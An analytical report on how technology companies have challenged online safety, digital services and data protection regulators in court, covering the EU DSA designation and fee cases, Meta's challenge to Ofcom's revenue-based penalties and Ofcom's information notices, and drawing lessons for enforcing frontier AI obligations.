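# What court challenges to online safety, digital services and data protection regulators suggest about the enforceability of frontier AI rules

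## What can a company challenge, and who decides?

Frontier AI obligations are legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as publishing a safety framework, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. These duties are new, and courts have tested few of them. Technology companies have spent years fighting the regulators that enforce older online safety, digital services and data protection laws in court, and those cases are the closest record of what happens when a company with a large legal budget sues instead of complying.

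The two fields have also begun to overlap. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT under the EU's strictest rules for online services, and it must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the decision could reach well into frontier labs' products, though they expect many questions to be settled only as the Commission starts supervising.

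### The regulators and their penalties

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires search engines and services that carry users' posts to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of harm to children. The Act caps a penalty at £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom sets the penalty itself, but it needs a court order to recover the money in England and Wales if the company does not pay.

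The Act gives a right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which ranks with the High Court, against Ofcom's decisions to put a service in a category with extra duties (or refuse to take it out), order it to use particular technology against terrorist or child abuse material, find a breach, or impose a penalty. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that any other challenge goes by judicial review to the Administrative Court, which is part of the High Court.

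The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. There are now 28, and national authorities supervise smaller services. The Act, in the text the Council of the EU published in 2022, allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for a breach, and up to 1% for a false, incomplete or missing answer to an information demand. A company can then face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. The EU's General Court hears challenges, and its rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law.

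Each EU member state has its own data protection authority to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead on cross-border cases, and for much of the industry that country is Ireland. If other authorities object to the lead authority's draft decision and neither side gives way, the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company contests the fine in the courts of the lead authority's country and the Board's decision in the EU's General Court, so one investigation can lead to lawsuits in two court systems. The UK kept a close copy of the GDPR when it left the EU. Its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine up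 to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, and appeals go to the First-tier Tribunal.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can issue infringement notices but has to ask the Federal Court for a civil penalty. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia ordered X Corp, the owner of the social network X, to pay A$650,000 for failing to answer fully a February 2023 notice about child abuse material. A platform that fails to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts now risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, and Pinsent Masons reports a government plan to double that. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care Act that could expose the largest companies to multibillion-dollar fines, according to AsiaOne's *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). As introduced, the bill capped fines at A$109.2 million and covered AI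 chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* (2026). A company that objects to one of the Commissioner's decisions can, depending on the decision, ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to decide the matter afresh or ask the Federal Court for judicial review.

In the United States, state attorneys general, the chief law officers of the states, handle much of the enforcement of online safety law. Each statute sets its own maximum penalty, often as a sum per violation. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, for example, provides for up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. At the lower rate, a service with a million child users could in theory face a penalty of $2.5 billion. An attorney general has to prove the violation in court, but companies and their trade associations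 often sue the attorney general first, asking a federal district court to block enforcement before it begins. Appeals go to a federal court of appeals and then to the Supreme Court, if it agrees to take the case.

### Five targets

A company can challenge the statute, its own designation or fee, a demand for information, a finding of breach and the fine attached to it, or the regulator's power to act across borders. The potential gain differs a good deal between these challenges.

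A successful challenge to a statute can free every company the statute covers. American courts can refuse to enforce a law that violates the Constitution, and companies there often bring facial challenges, which claim that a law is invalid in all or most of its applications, not only as applied to the company suing. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash regulations that ministers make under one, so the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, challenged the regulations that sort services into categories. In Australia, X Corp similarly asked the Federal Court to declare that an industry standard on the worst classes of illegal material either does not apply to its service or is invalid. eSafety (2025) listed that case as unfinished in December 2025. In the EU, a company contesting a decision against it can argue that the provision behind the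 decision is unlawful.

A challenge to designation is narrower. Designation is the regulator's decision that a company or service falls into a category with heavier duties, and a company that overturns it escapes those duties while its competitors stay bound. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes challenges by Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and several pornography sites to their designations under the DSA. Classification can be hard even for the regulator. The Commission took just under a year to decide on ChatGPT, The Next Web reports. Fees belong with designation because both the British and the EU regimes charge the industry for its own supervision, and a company can dispute whether it should pay or how the regulator calculated the bill. Ofcom recovers all of its annual costs, about £90 million, this way, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

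Information demands, which are legally binding orders to hand over data or answer questions, come early in an investigation, so a dispute over one can delay the later steps. Under the DSA, the Commission can send a simple request, where the company risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. It can also adopt a formal decision, where the company can be fined for not answering as well and has a right to go to court. Ofcom's information powers extend to watching a service's algorithms operate in real time. Companies cannot appeal Ofcom's information demands to the Upper Tribunal and can challenge them only through judicial review.

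Regulators must follow a set procedure before finding a breach, and a company may later challenge any step of it. Under the DSA, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 14 days for a reply, give the company access to its file on negotiated terms, and rely only on objections that the company has had a chance to answer. Ofcom must first issue a provisional notice, and its final penalty normally cannot exceed the one proposed in that notice.

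A company based abroad can also argue that the regulator has no power over it. It can raise this as a defence, or ignore the fine and leave the regulator to find a court that will enforce it. It can also sue the regulator in the company's home country, where it will have to overcome foreign sovereign immunity, the rule that generally shields a state and its agencies from suits in another state's courts.

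### How closely the courts look

Judicial review checks whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge asks whether the regulator had the power it used, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion open to a reasonable decision-maker, not whether the conclusion was the best one. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the Upper Tribunal to decide appeals against Ofcom on the same principles. The tribunal can dismiss the appeal or quash the decision, but it must send a quashed decision back to Ofcom for reconsideration and cannot reduce a fine itself.

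In a merits appeal, the tribunal can replace the regulator's judgment with its own. The First-tier Tribunal does this with ICO fines, deciding disputed facts on the civil standard of proof (more likely than not), as the Upper Tribunal confirmed in *Doorstep Dispensaree Ltd v the Information Commissioner* (2023). The UK's competition tribunal goes further in most appeals under the Competition Act and can change the penalty or make any other decision that the authority could have made, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *About the Tribunal*. Regulators' decisions are more vulnerable in merits appeals. Australia's review tribunal, for example, set aside a removal notice to X Corp because, on its own reading of the material, the post did not meet the statutory threshold. The British arrangement is a little odd, since tribunals review data protection fines, which are capped at 4% of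 turnover, more closely than online safety fines, which are capped at 10%.

Judicial review challenges are hard to win, but not impossible. In the Wikimedia case, the High Court was reluctant to second-guess regulations that rested on expert advice and had Parliament's approval, and it left them in place. Lawyers on a panel that Baker McKenzie reported on pointed out that other cases will depend on what the words of the Act mean. Judges decide that for themselves and give much less weight to a regulator's expertise.

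In an EU annulment action, a company asks the General Court to cancel an EU institution's decision. The court reviews the decision's legality, on grounds of lack of competence, a serious procedural fault, breach of the Treaties or other EU law, or misuse of power. It has traditionally intervened in complex technical or economic judgments only for a manifest error. The EU courts have wider powers over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase under what the treaties call "unlimited jurisdiction". A company that contests a DSA fine therefore risks having it increased, which could not happen in the Upper Tribunal.

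In American constitutional review, courts decide whether the legislature had the power to pass the law at all. If the law restricts speech or compels a company to speak, the state often has to justify it with evidence. If the state fails to persuade the judge, the judge can bar the attorney general from enforcing the law against the companies that sued. So although a British judge would have little to review in a disclosure duty that Parliament enacted in plain words, the same kind of duty may be open to challenge in the United States before anyone has broken it.

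### Losing the case and gaining two years

Durability and enforcement speed are two useful measures for assessing the record. Durability is whether an obligation is still in force, in substance, after the courts have decided the challenges to it. Enforcement speed is the time from when a regulator opens an investigation or issues a demand to an order the company obeys or a penalty it pays. A regulator can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

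Suppose a regulator opens an investigation in January 2027 because an AI developer, Calder Systems, has not published a risk assessment that the law requires. In January 2028 it orders Calder to publish and fines it £20 million. Calder goes to court and persuades the judge to suspend both until judgment. In January 2030 the court rejects all of Calder's arguments, and Calder publishes and pays. The legal duty survived the challenge unchanged, but enforcing it took three years, two of them spent on the lawsuit. During those two years the public did not see the assessment, Calder may well have retired the model it described, and Calder kept the £20 million, earning about £2 million at 5% a year. If its legal costs were lower than that and it owed no interest on the fine, Calder made a profit from the lawsuit despite losing. If the judge had refused to suspend the order, Calder would have had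 to publish in 2028.

In Britain, a company can get this pause without a judge's order if it appeals against its entry in one of Ofcom's categories, because it does not have to meet the extra duties until the appeal ends. Challenges to data protection fines can also take years. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 over its handling of children's data. Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ICO on the preliminary issue of whether it had the power to impose that fine. The ruling did not decide whether TikTok deserved the fine.

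Losing an appeal against Ofcom will also be fairly cheap, because a company will have to pay Ofcom's legal costs only if it has behaved unreasonably. Ofcom wanted the loser of an Upper Tribunal appeal to pay the winner's costs, and warned that the expense of defending its decisions could discourage it from taking some of them. The Tribunal Procedure Committee, which writes the tribunal's rules, leaned towards agreeing in February 2026 but later changed its mind. Its *Reply to Consultation on possible amendments* (2026) reasons that Ofcom can recover its legal costs through the fees it charges the industry. The respondents to the consultation, including Wikimedia and two trade associations, had worried mostly about small services and charities that could not afford to lose, but the rule protects the largest companies equally.

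Companies also have reasons not to sue. A lawsuit can sour a company's dealings with a regulator it will face for years, and the press may report even a technical dispute as a fight against child safety. Under the DSA, a company also can't use litigation to wait out the five-year limit on the Commission's power to fine, because the limit stops running while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts.

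## Have courts let regulators decide who is covered and who pays?

Courts have mostly let regulators decide who is covered and who pays. The EU's General Court has ruled on three companies' challenges to their designation under the DSA, and all three lost. In Britain, the High Court upheld the thresholds that sort services into categories under the Online Safety Act. Meta and TikTok won cases over the fees that the European Commission charges them for supervision, but the court let the Commission keep the money while it corrected its mistake. A larger dispute, over whether Ofcom can base fees and maximum fines on a company's worldwide revenue, reached the High Court in October 2026.

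### How many people use Zalando?

Once the Commission has designated a service for reaching 45 million monthly EU users, the company behind it must assess and reduce the risks that the service poses to society, pay for an independent audit, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, publish an archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to some of its data. The Commission designated Amazon's store and Zalando's fashion site on 25 April 2023, and both companies sued. Google, over its shopping service, and several pornography sites have also gone to court. Peers gives the state of the main cases as of 18 October 2026:

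| Service | General Court | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando | Lost, 3 September 2025 | Zalando's appeal pending (C-724/25 P) |
| Amazon Store | Lost, 19 November 2025 | Amazon's appeal (C-40/26 P) and the Commission's cross-appeal (C-47/26 P) pending |
| Stripchat | Lost, 14 October 2026 | Time to appeal runs until late December 2026 |
| Pornhub, XNXX, XVideos | No judgment yet | General Court to rule |

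The Zalando judgment came 28 months after the company's designation, and the Amazon judgment came almost 31 months after Amazon's. Both companies had to comply in the meantime, except that Amazon's duty to publish its advertising archive was temporarily suspended.

Zalando's main argument was about how many of its users should count. It sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers use the site through a "Partner Programme". Only the Partner Programme makes Zalando an online platform under the DSA, because that is the only place where it publishes information supplied by others. Courthouse News reports that Zalando counted about 83.3 million monthly users in early 2023 but argued that only around 30 million should count. It based the lower figure on the value of the outside sellers' sales.

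The General Court accepted the Commission's figure of 83 million Zalando users. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that a person counts as a user just by seeing an outside seller's information, such as a product's name or photograph. When Zalando and an outside seller both stocked an item, it had a single page on the site, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it.

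A company that can't separate its audiences therefore has to accept the higher count, which seems reasonable because the company designs the pages and holds the data. But Zalando fairly complained that there is no common method for counting users, which it said leads to the law being applied inconsistently, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*. A week after the Zalando ruling, the General Court annulled the Meta and TikTok fee decisions because the Commission had not properly adopted such a method.

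### Amazon's attack on the threshold

Amazon could not dispute its user count, because it had published a figure above 45 million in February 2023. It argued instead that the threshold was unlawful as applied to marketplaces, since they do not create the risks that the DSA's heavier duties address. The Commission objected that Amazon was actually challenging those duties, which were not the legal basis for the designation. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union agreed to consider the argument, because the designation would be invalid if the threshold were.

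The court agreed with Amazon that the duties interfere with a company's freedom to conduct a business, since they can be expensive and force it to reorganise. But lawmakers have broad discretion over political, economic and social choices, and a court will overturn such a choice only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. Under that standard of review, Amazon could not win on this point just by showing that a less burdensome law was possible.

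On equal treatment, Amazon complained that the DSA groups marketplaces with social networks, which it considered much riskier, while sparing smaller marketplaces and retailers that sell only their own goods. The court found that marketplaces can also spread illegal or harmful material, based partly on Amazon's own rules for advertisers, which ban political campaigning, religious advocacy and discriminatory content. Amazon conceded that illegal products could appear on marketplaces but said they were more common on small sites. The court answered that a large site can expose many more people to them, even if its checks have worked well so far. Retailers are different because they know what they publish, whereas several million sellers use Amazon's store and the law shields Amazon from liability for illegal material it does not know about.

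Amazon and a German trade association also suggested that lawmakers could have chosen companies by the nature of their services, or let a company above the threshold show that it should not be covered, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. The Commission had considered such criteria when it drafted the law and rejected them as slower, more expensive and less certain. Neither Amazon nor the association disputed that designation would have taken longer. A numerical threshold can therefore be lawful in the EU even if it catches some companies that pose little risk, when a more careful test would delay the regime. This reasoning could also help to defend laws that select AI models by the computing power used to train them.

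Amazon's evidence was weak on some points. The company did not estimate what the changes to its computer systems would cost, and the court said that consumer protection could justify even significant costs. Amazon also submitted an economic study to show that the advertising archive would help competitors copy successful campaigns, but that study relied on another from 1953, which the court doubted applied to online platforms.

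The court examined the disclosure duties more closely. It accepted that the advertising archive and researchers' access to data could force Amazon to reveal confidential information, and it asked whether the duties went further than strictly necessary, but it still found for the Commission. The archive does not show how well an advertisement performed, which Amazon had described as the most sensitive information, and researchers must prove that they can keep confidential data secure. Amazon proposed opening the archive only to researchers and authorities, but that would have prevented consumers, journalists and consumer groups from checking the advertisements themselves. AI developers who challenge a duty to publish safety information in the EU could find it similarly hard to win if the law already protects their most sensitive secrets.

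### Stripchat and the other pornography sites

Technius, the Cypriot company behind the live-streaming pornography site Stripchat, continued its case after the Commission dropped the site's designation in 2025. The summary in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) indicates that the General Court found the company still had an interest in a ruling. Technius challenged the threshold on grounds of legal certainty and equal treatment. The case also covered the Commission's duty to give reasons and the company's right to a hearing. Germany, the European Parliament, the Council and Article 19, a free-expression organisation, supported the Commission.

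The court's willingness to decide the case after the Commission withdrew the designation makes it harder for regulators to avoid a precedent by releasing companies that look likely to win. Technius also had money at stake, since it is separately contesting the supervisory fee that the Commission set for Stripchat in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit over supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat under Digital Services Act*.

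The cases of Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos are still pending. After three judgments in the Commission's favour, a general challenge to the threshold is unlikely to succeed in the General Court. The sites have a better chance if they can show a mistake in their own designations, such as a wrong user count, or if the Court of Justice takes a different view in the Amazon or Zalando appeals.

### Britain's categories

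Under the Online Safety Act, ministers set the thresholds in regulations after taking advice from Ofcom, and Ofcom then decides which services meet them. Category 1, which carries the most duties, covers services that use a recommender system and have more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share content.

The Wikimedia Foundation feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1 and challenged the regulations in the first judicial review under the Act. A Category 1 service must offer adult users a way to verify their identity and let them filter out unverified users. Many of Wikipedia's volunteer editors work under pseudonyms, and the foundation argued that these duties would expose them to harm and disrupt how they write and correct articles. Its legal case was that ministers had not properly considered how a service's size and features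 affect the spread of content, and that it was irrational to set thresholds that could catch a service so unlike a social network.

The High Court dismissed the claim on 11 August 2025. It declined to rule on Wikimedia's human rights arguments because Ofcom had not yet put Wikipedia in any category. But Mr Justice Johnson warned that his decision did not allow Ofcom and ministers to run the regime in a way that would significantly impede Wikipedia's operations. If they did, they would have to justify it as proportionate, and Wikimedia could sue again.

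Wikimedia and Amazon both complained that a broad threshold had caught a service the law was not aimed at, and neither court struck the threshold down. Amazon sued after it was designated, and the court fully addressed its fundamental rights arguments. Wikimedia sued before Ofcom had acted, so it lost its challenge to the regulations but can still argue its case about Wikipedia itself.

Meta has also contested the category of its messaging service, WhatsApp. Such a challenge leaves the thresholds in place for other services, but it can delay the company's extra duties until the appeal ends.

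### A valid fee in the wrong document

Each designated service's share of the Commission's supervision costs depends mainly on its number of users. For the 2023 fees, the Commission did not trust the companies' own counts because they had used different methods and some claimed their data was confidential. It took figures from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, applied one method to every service, and attached that method to each company's fee decision. Meta and TikTok sued, and on 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions against both.

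In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), TikTok first argued that the Commission had to calculate the fee from the numbers that the companies had reported. The General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission could use outside data and a common method, because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others and the Commission had good reason to doubt that figures from different methods were comparable.

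The Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The DSA requires the detailed method for setting fees to be in a delegated act, which fills in details of a law for everyone. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting one, and the European Parliament and the Council can then block it. The Commission had adopted a delegated act, but it listed only the possible sources of user numbers and did not explain how to calculate them. The method appeared only in the individual fee decisions. These were implementing acts, which apply the law, in this case by setting one company's bill, and Parliament and the Council could not block them.

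The Commission replied that the attachment only explained its reasoning. The court pointed out that the same text applied to every company and had "methodology" in its title. The Commission also said that a detailed delegated act would need updating every year and could expose confidential data. But the DSA expressly requires a detailed method, and the attachment did not contain the confidential data either.

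Annulling the decisions would normally have ended their effect and required the Commission to refund the fees. The court kept the decisions in force temporarily because it had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and because refunds could have left the Commission without enough money to supervise the companies. It gave the Commission up to 12 months to adopt a proper method and set the fees again.

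Those 12 months start only when the judgment becomes final, and an appeal postpones that date. The Commission appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and TikTok's case was also under appeal by March 2026. Even if the Commission loses again, it can keep the 2023 fees until the appeals end and for up to a year afterwards.

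It has also continued to charge the designated companies. The fees totalled €54.8 million in 2025, and all the companies paid by the 31 December deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Some companies are still challenging the fees in court, and the report lists eleven open cases: two over the 2023 decisions, three over those from 2024 and six over those from 2025. Amazon, Google, Zalando and Stripchat have now joined Meta and TikTok in suing.

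The newer cases could affect how much each company pays. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that companies object to the user figures and to the use of group-wide profits. The DSA caps a provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income, so the cap rises if the Commission counts the whole group's profits. TikTok made an argument about the cap in its first case too, but the General Court did not need to decide it after finding the error of form. The Commission could therefore still lose on the calculation even if its delegated act has no flaws.

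### Meta, Ofcom and worldwide revenue

Meta's case against Ofcom involves much larger sums. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its "qualifying worldwide revenue", or £18 million if that is more. It also uses companies' revenue to divide up the fees that pay for the regime. Ofcom had to define qualifying worldwide revenue, and Meta argues that its definition goes further than the Act allows. Sir Mark Warby, President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Nicklin heard the case, and the interveners included a technology trade association and Epic Games (Hickie, 2026). The court had not ruled when the hearing ended on 14 October 2026.

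Suppose a company has qualifying revenue of £120 billion worldwide, including £6 billion from the UK. Ofcom could fine it up to £12 billion if the ceiling is based on worldwide revenue, but only up to £600 million if it is based on UK revenue. A company with £100 million worldwide and £20 million in the UK would face an £18 million ceiling either way, because 10% of either figure is less than that. Only companies with worldwide revenue above £180 million would gain from a UK-based ceiling.

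For fees, the choice changes how companies split Ofcom's costs. Suppose Orrin shares Ofcom's annual costs of about £90 million with one other company, which also earns £6 billion in the UK but only £30 billion worldwide, and each pays in proportion to its revenue. On worldwide revenue, Orrin pays £72 million and the other company £18 million. On UK revenue, they pay £45 million each. Ofcom collects the same total either way, so a win for Meta on fees would mostly move the cost to other companies, while a win on penalties would lower the maximum penalty Ofcom could impose.

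*Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta's barrister called Ofcom's approach "troubling" and said it could leave companies such as Meta paying the vast majority of Ofcom's costs, although the Act covers many other services. Meta wants fees and penalties to reflect the regulated services in the countries where they operate, and says Ofcom could still impose substantial fines on that basis. It also disputes how Ofcom calculates a fine when several services with the same owner are jointly liable. According to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*, Meta told the court that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude".

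Ofcom replies that it "struck a careful balance" and that the rules set only the maximum fine, not the amount a company would pay. Its barrister called Meta's challenge to Ofcom's expertise "outlandish". The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation intervened on Ofcom's side, arguing that Parliament wanted a strong deterrent.

Meta has a reasonable point about the fees, because a company's worldwide revenue is a poor measure of how much work it creates for a British regulator. Its argument on penalties looks weaker. Parliament put the word "worldwide" in the Act, and a ceiling based only on UK revenue would give that word little effect. Alexandros Antoniou, a media law lecturer whom Stanciuc quotes, also thinks Meta's broadest challenge would be hard to sustain. A narrower win, for example on joint liability, seems more plausible. Ofcom can't count on much deference from the courts on these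 points, because they depend on the wording of the Act. If Meta wins, Ofcom may have to rewrite its definition and recalculate some fees, but Meta's safety duties will stay the same.

### The Digital Markets Act cases

Court challenges under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, have had similar results. The Act imposes extra duties on companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". A company above the thresholds can still try to show that it should not count as a gatekeeper, so it has more grounds to contest its designation than Amazon had under the DSA.

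TikTok's owner, ByteDance, tried this and lost in July 2024. It argued that its high market value came mostly from its business in China, but the General Court held that the Commission could rely on that value together with TikTok's large number of EU users. Apple lost its challenge over the iPhone's operating system and the App Store on 8 July 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026).

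In June 2026, the court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling goods. Meta had also contested the designation of Messenger, so it won only part of its case. The ruling changed little in practice because the Commission had withdrawn Marketplace's designation a year earlier, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026).

### Which mistakes cost the regulator

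Companies have lost when they argued that a threshold was too broad or treated them unfairly, but the Commission lost the fee cases because it had skipped a procedure the DSA required. Judges can check for such an error without reviewing anyone's assessment of the risks, and a regulator can usually fix it by adopting the same rule again through the correct procedure.

None of these judgments has freed a company from a duty it would otherwise still have. Meta and TikTok still owe a fee for 2023, although the amount may change, and Marketplace was already outside the regime when Meta won. But regulators may be more vulnerable than the fee cases suggest. The General Court kept the fee decisions in force largely to protect the Commission's budget. If a company overturned its designation because of a similar error, that reason would not apply, and the company might escape the heavier duties until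 the Commission designated it again.

An error in counting users could have a more lasting effect. If the court accepted Zalando's figure of 30 million users on appeal, the site would fall well below the threshold, and the Commission could not restore the designation just by redoing the paperwork. Other companies that mix their own material with other people's could then ask for their users to be recounted too.

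## Can regulators make companies hand over information?

Courts in Britain, Australia and the EU have backed regulators in three major disputes over information demands, although two took years. Such demands matter for AI because many frontier AI obligations require companies to give regulators information. A regulator that can't get information from a company will also struggle to judge whether the company has met its other duties.

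| Regulator and company | Demand | First full judgment | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom and Meta, TikTok and X | February 2026 | 30 October 2026 | 8 to 9 months |
| eSafety and X Corp | February 2023 | October 2024 | About 19 months |
| European Commission and Meta | May 2020 | May 2023 | About 36 months |

### Ofcom's February notices

Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand "any information that they require" to carry out its online safety functions, or to decide whether to use them. In February 2026 Ofcom used this power to send notices to Meta, WhatsApp, TikTok and X. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the notices asked for six kinds of data, including user numbers, content moderation figures and the number of appeals UK users had made against moderation decisions. Ofcom wanted figures going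 back to January 2024, including how many posts the platforms had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content.

Failing to comply with a notice is a criminal offence under the Act and can also lead to a fine. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who may be personally liable.

Meta, TikTok and X went to court over Ofcom's demands for data under the Online Safety Act. X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator in any country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, reports that Meta said Ofcom wanted "wide-ranging and granular information" about seven of its services without a clearly defined purpose. Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new regime was working, and that it had already narrowed its request before the notices took effect. The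 companies also seem to have expected further demands. Crane (2026), in *Amy Rogers KC, Christopher Knight KC, Rupert Paines and Hannah Slarks*, described the notices as the launch of a "new rolling data-gathering regime", although barristers from her chambers were acting for X and Meta.

Lord Justice Singh and Mrs Justice Collins Rice heard the case from 5 to 7 October and dismissed it on 30 October. It was the first judicial review to test Ofcom's information powers under the Act. A company needs the court's permission to bring a judicial review, which judges refuse when a claim has no realistic prospect of success. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) sets out the companies' five grounds. The court refused permission on four of them as unarguable. It gave permission on the fifth, proportionality, but then rejected it.

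### Did Ofcom use the wrong power?

The companies' most interesting argument was that Ofcom had used its general power to avoid the limits on a different one, and so get more data, sooner, than Parliament had intended. The Act has a separate transparency regime, under which Ofcom can require certain categories of service to produce reports on how they deal with harmful content. Those reports cover less information than the February notices did, and the regime could not have taken effect until June 2026.

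The court accepted the legal principle behind this, that a public authority can't use a general power to get around the safeguards on a more specific one. But the judges found that the two powers have "different purposes". The transparency regime is about publishing information, whereas Ofcom wanted the February data for its own use and might not be allowed to publish it. The judges also drew the opposite conclusion from the dates, reasoning that Parliament wanted the new regime to work and so was unlikely to have meant Ofcom to go without its information power until the transparency reports began.

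The companies next argued that Ofcom did not "require" the data, because it had not tied the request to a particular decision. *Tech giants face tougher Ofcom demands after High Court ruling* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the court held that Ofcom could collect information to inform future decisions without first naming an investigation or a proposed rule change. This is probably the most valuable part of the judgment for Ofcom, because a regulator often might need a company's answers before it can tell whether to suspect a breach. Meta's complaint about purpose still has some merit, since a power to gather information for decisions that nobody has yet planned could justify very broad requests. Proportionality is now the main limit on such requests.

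Two procedural arguments also failed. In one, the companies said Ofcom should have assessed the impact of the notices, because the Communications Act 2003 requires it to do so for some important proposals. The judges found that individual notices did not reach the threshold for an assessment (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands*).

Only TikTok argued that Ofcom appeared to have made up its mind in advance. It said Ofcom had wanted an in-house database of platform data since at least late 2024 and had been "working in reverse" to find a legal reason for one. The test was whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that Ofcom's mind was closed. The court accepted that Ofcom may have wanted such information for some time. But a regulator is allowed to lean towards a decision, even strongly, if it remains willing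 to change its mind, and Ofcom had consulted before it issued the notices.

### The missing cost figures

Section 100 requires a notice to be proportionate, and the companies also relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court had to weigh the burden of answering against Ofcom's need for the data. X said its notice would cost it millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). The problem for X and the other companies was that a large total did not show how much of the cost came from the notice.

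The judges wanted to know what resources the companies would need to answer Ofcom's notices, beyond what they would spend anyway on their existing duties. Koopman explains that the companies had not shown this. The companies had also suggested that Ofcom could have asked for less and still got what it needed, but the judges replied that a "general assertion that less burdensome notices could have been issued" was not enough.

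Suppose a company says that answering a notice will cost £3 million, but it would have spent £2.2 million of that anyway on moderation records and the risk assessments that the Act already requires. The notice adds only £800,000, which is the amount the company needs to support with evidence. If it also wants to argue that a narrower notice would have been enough, it should be able to identify the data it would leave out, estimate the saving and explain why Ofcom could manage without that data.

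It's fair to expect companies to show how much work an information request would take, because they know their own systems and Ofcom doesn't. If the next platform to sue records the extra engineering hours for each metric, it would have a stronger case than the one the High Court rejected, particularly if it has to create some of the metrics.

AI developers may find this easier than social media companies did. Handing over existing test results adds little cost, but a developer asked to run new tests on a large model can point to a separate bill for computing time and staff. After the ruling, an AI regulator has good reason to ask first for documents the company already holds.

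### Eight months for an answer

At least eight months passed between the notices and the ruling. Most of that time was before the hearing, and the court gave judgment 23 days after it.

Ofcom was apparently still waiting for at least some of the data when the court ruled. *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026), written that day, reported that the companies "must provide" it after losing. Starting a judicial review does not automatically suspend a notice, so a company that wants to withhold its answers safely needs a court order or the regulator's agreement.

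The Straits Times reports that TikTok said it was considering the judgment. Meta said it was disappointed and that information-gathering on this scale went beyond what was necessary or proportionate. Neither company announced an appeal that day. Companies ordinarily have seven days to challenge a refusal of permission and 21 days to appeal against the dismissal of a claim, so the later deadline was 20 November.

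Even complete answers may be of little use to Ofcom if it can't tell whether they are accurate. The law firm Linklaters notes that in May 2026 Ofcom was considering using its inspection powers to check companies' responses. These powers let it commission a report from an outside expert or watch a platform's systems at work, and Ofcom had previously suggested it would keep them for the most serious cases. An AI regulator would have the same problem, and it might be worse, because outsiders can count deleted posts more easily than they can tell whether a developer tested a model properly.

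### The company that no longer existed

X Corp disputed whether it had to answer questions from Australia's eSafety Commissioner at all. In February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter Inc. a notice with questions about how it dealt with child sexual exploitation material. In March, before the answers were due, Twitter Inc. merged into X Corp and ceased to exist.

X Corp responded, but eSafety found that it had left some questions blank and answered others incompletely or inaccurately. These included questions about how quickly the platform responded to reports of child sexual exploitation and what it did to detect it in livestreams. In October 2023 eSafety issued an infringement notice for A$610,500. X Corp didn't pay and asked the Federal Court for judicial review. eSafety started a civil penalty case that December.

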